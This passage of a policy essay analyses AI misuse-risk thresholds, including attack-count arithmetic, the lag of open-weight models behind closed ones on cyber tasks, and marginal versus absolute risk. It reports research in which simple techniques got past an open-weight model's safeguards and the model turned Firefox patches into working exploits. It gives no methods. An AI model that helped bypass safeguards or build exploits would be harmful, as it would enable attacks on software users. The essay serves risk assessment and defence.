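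In both cases, a graph of harm against capability is flat, and a measurement ceiling can also make it flat. Developers therefore need to know how often attempts succeed, as well as whether better models change that rate.

### High ceilings and the number of attempts

The number of successful attacks to expect is:

expected successes = attempts × success rate

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts and 90% of them succeed.

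| Change | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Better model | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Cheaper access | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Both | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |

The better model adds 0.5 successes and a perfect one would add only 1, while cheaper access adds 891. With 1,000 attempts, the better model adds 50 successes, so capability matters more when many people have access, but still much less than access does.

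This assumes that attackers don't run out of targets and that every success does the same damage. A stronger model would matter more if it made each success more destructive.

Large numbers of moderate attacks can also fall outside a policy that covers only single incidents. If each of the 900 attacks did $5 million of damage, the total would be $4.5 billion, but each attack would be far below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

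Lower prices let a given budget buy more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so neither could improve its success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A budget of $10,000 would buy 800 attempts with Opus 4.5 and about 35,700 with V4-Pro. This cost advantage may not carry over to harder work, since V4-Pro got less far than older closed models in a long simulated attack.

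Safeguards reduce the number of attempts that make progress. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

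A weaker model can be far more dangerous than a stronger one if its safeguards are worse. If 1,000 attackers used a model with a 90% success rate and 64% of them got past its safeguards, 576 would succeed. If they used a stronger model with a 95% success rate and safeguards that stopped 99% of them, fewer than 10 would succeed.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

On tests of cyber ability, the best open-weight models are now roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

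| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability index | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

AISI ran the short tasks and the simulated attack. It considers the attack result weaker evidence because it has few networks for such simulations. The cyber index figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the general figure comes from another analysis by Epoch AI.

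The cyber lag on AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk. The general lag has grown slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public benchmarks.

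Some open-weight models are much further behind in cyber capability than others. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen reported that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

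AISI also warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had come close, scoring 160 on the cyber index compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

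By then the best closed models had reached 171, but for some attacks that lead makes no difference. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time with any model that scores at least 160, against defences that don't change. Closed models could be used for it by April, and open-weight models by about October. After that, an attacker with an open-weight model would succeed as often as one with a closed model, however far ahead the closed models are.

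Defenders can use the months in between. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### What a threshold for new frontier models misses

A threshold that applies only to the most capable new models would not have covered GLM-5.3, which scored 11 points below the leaders. Yet in a test on Epoch AI's list of findings, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

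The White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews have had the same gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that they covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open-weight ones.

Attackers also use closed models other than the strongest. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not Mythos, partly because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Still, Anthropic considers the main danger to be that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, and a cheap model may be enough for that.

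A threshold for new models also misses changes that happen between releases, such as price cuts, failed safeguards and new ways of getting more out of an existing model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Developers can't monitor or block the use of models that people run on their own hardware.

### Low ceilings and the obstacle behind them

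When the ceiling is low, changes outside the model need attention because they can greatly alter the risk per attempt. In the biological example, perfect planning gives a 10% overall success rate if hands-on work succeeds 10% of the time. If easier access to training or equipment raised hands-on success to 50%, the overall rate would rise to 50% without a new model.

Improvements that seemed unimportant would then start to matter. In the same example, improving planning from 80% to 100% added only 2 percentage points, but it would add 10 if hands-on success were 50%. Developers who ignored the improvement because of the low ceiling would have underestimated what their model could do once the obstacle was gone.

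The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends considering the whole supply chain for a biological weapon, including protections unrelated to AI. Those protections can weaken without any AI developer noticing. AI persuasion may also be limited by something that could change, since few people now choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot.

### Marginal and absolute risk

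*Marginal risk* is the expected harm that one model adds, given what attackers can already use. *Absolute risk* is all the expected harm done with the model, whether or not attackers could have used something else.

Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers using them succeed 900 times a year, or 90 times per model. If one company withdraws its model, its attackers switch to the other nine and still succeed 900 times a year. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, although its absolute risk is 90 successful attacks a year. If all ten companies withdrew their models, all 900 successful attacks would stop.

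The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a company's decision would change. In this example, a company that withdraws its model prevents no attacks and takes the model away from legitimate users, some of whom may be defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

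The cost calculation for safeguards can also account for marginal risk. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 9 units and prevented 90% of expected harm, so they were worth using once expected harm exceeded 10. If half of the attackers they stopped then switched to an equally good unprotected model, the safeguards would prevent only 45% of the harm, and expected harm would have to exceed 20 to justify them. If 95% switched, the safeguards would prevent only 4.5%, and expected harm would have to exceed 200.

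The argument for absolute risk is that the public suffers all 900 attacks, even though every company can truthfully say it added none of them. Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. The first company to release such a model adds most of the risk and the second adds little, but after the second release, the first company can no longer stop the attacks by withdrawing its model. If the second model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it.

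The baseline determines how much of this a threshold captures. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed year stops the baseline from drifting upwards, but warns that it may become too inflexible over time.

Governments should base policy mainly on absolute risk, because they can set rules for all ten companies. A company acting alone has a better case for using marginal risk, but only for misuse that attackers could easily carry out with another model. It also has to count the harm its model enables before an equivalent is available. If its model would enable 10 attacks a month without safeguards, and an equivalent model without safeguards comes out four months later, releasing the first model unprotected adds 40 attacks,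 even though its marginal risk is zero after that.

Anthropic's August report assesses both absolute and marginal risk, an approach that Mowshowitz welcomed. Its overall ratings are for absolute risk. According to a news summary on Webull, Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. The marginal assessment covers how much risk Anthropic adds given that other developers exist, and a separate section describes the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. Together these support a decision to keep operating even though the absolute risk is above zero.

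Reporting both makes it harder to hide a high total behind a small contribution. But absolute ratings are uncertain too. Mowshowitz points out that the August report retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The February models had not become more capable, so the change reflects a new judgement about the same systems.

### One group of users and one kind of harm

A ceiling for one group of users or one kind of harm doesn't imply a ceiling for others. Microsoft's 2025 framework, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, separates them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

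| User | Known threat | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | High, or Critical if highly dangerous |
| Person with some scientific training | High | Not specified |
| Person with little skill | Critical | Not specified |

Even if newer models give experts no more help with known threats, they could still make novices more capable every year or bring experts closer to developing new threats. A developer that tested only experts on known threats would see no improvement in their results and might wrongly conclude that its models had stopped adding biological risk.

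The Frontier Model Forum found that its members fully agreed only on measuring how much AI helps people with little skill. A developer that measures only this could make the opposite mistake, seeing no further gain for novices and overlooking the gain for experts.

### When to retire, keep or replace a threshold

A developer can retire a threshold if it has good evidence of an outcome ceiling for every group and kind of harm the threshold covers, and if safeguards on its own model would prevent too little harm to justify using them. When the ceiling is high, the second condition holds only if attackers can easily get an equally useful model without safeguards. If the ceiling is low, the remaining harm must be small and the obstacle that limits it must be likely to last. OpenAI gave a different reason when it stopped tracking persuasion, which was that the harm did not meet its definition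 of severe.

A threshold should stay if current models already enable serious harm and safeguards still keep most attackers from using them. It should then cover every model above it, including small and cheap ones. This is currently the case for the most difficult cyberattacks, because the leading closed models are 11 index points ahead of GLM-5.3. Restricting closed models does much less to prevent attacks that GLM-5.3 can already carry out, and faster security updates would probably help more against those.

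If harm levels off at a low ceiling because of an obstacle that could plausibly disappear, signs that the obstacle is weakening should trigger stronger safeguards. A biological policy could require them if novices began to succeed more often in laboratory trials, or if controls on dangerous materials weakened. Developers can run or fund the trials, but governments are better placed to monitor the materials. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack.

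This approach works only if developers can still add safeguards when the obstacle disappears. If the developer of a closed model has prepared stricter filters, it can switch them on for everyone within days. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so a low ceiling is a much weaker reason to release a model's weights than to postpone safeguards on a closed model.
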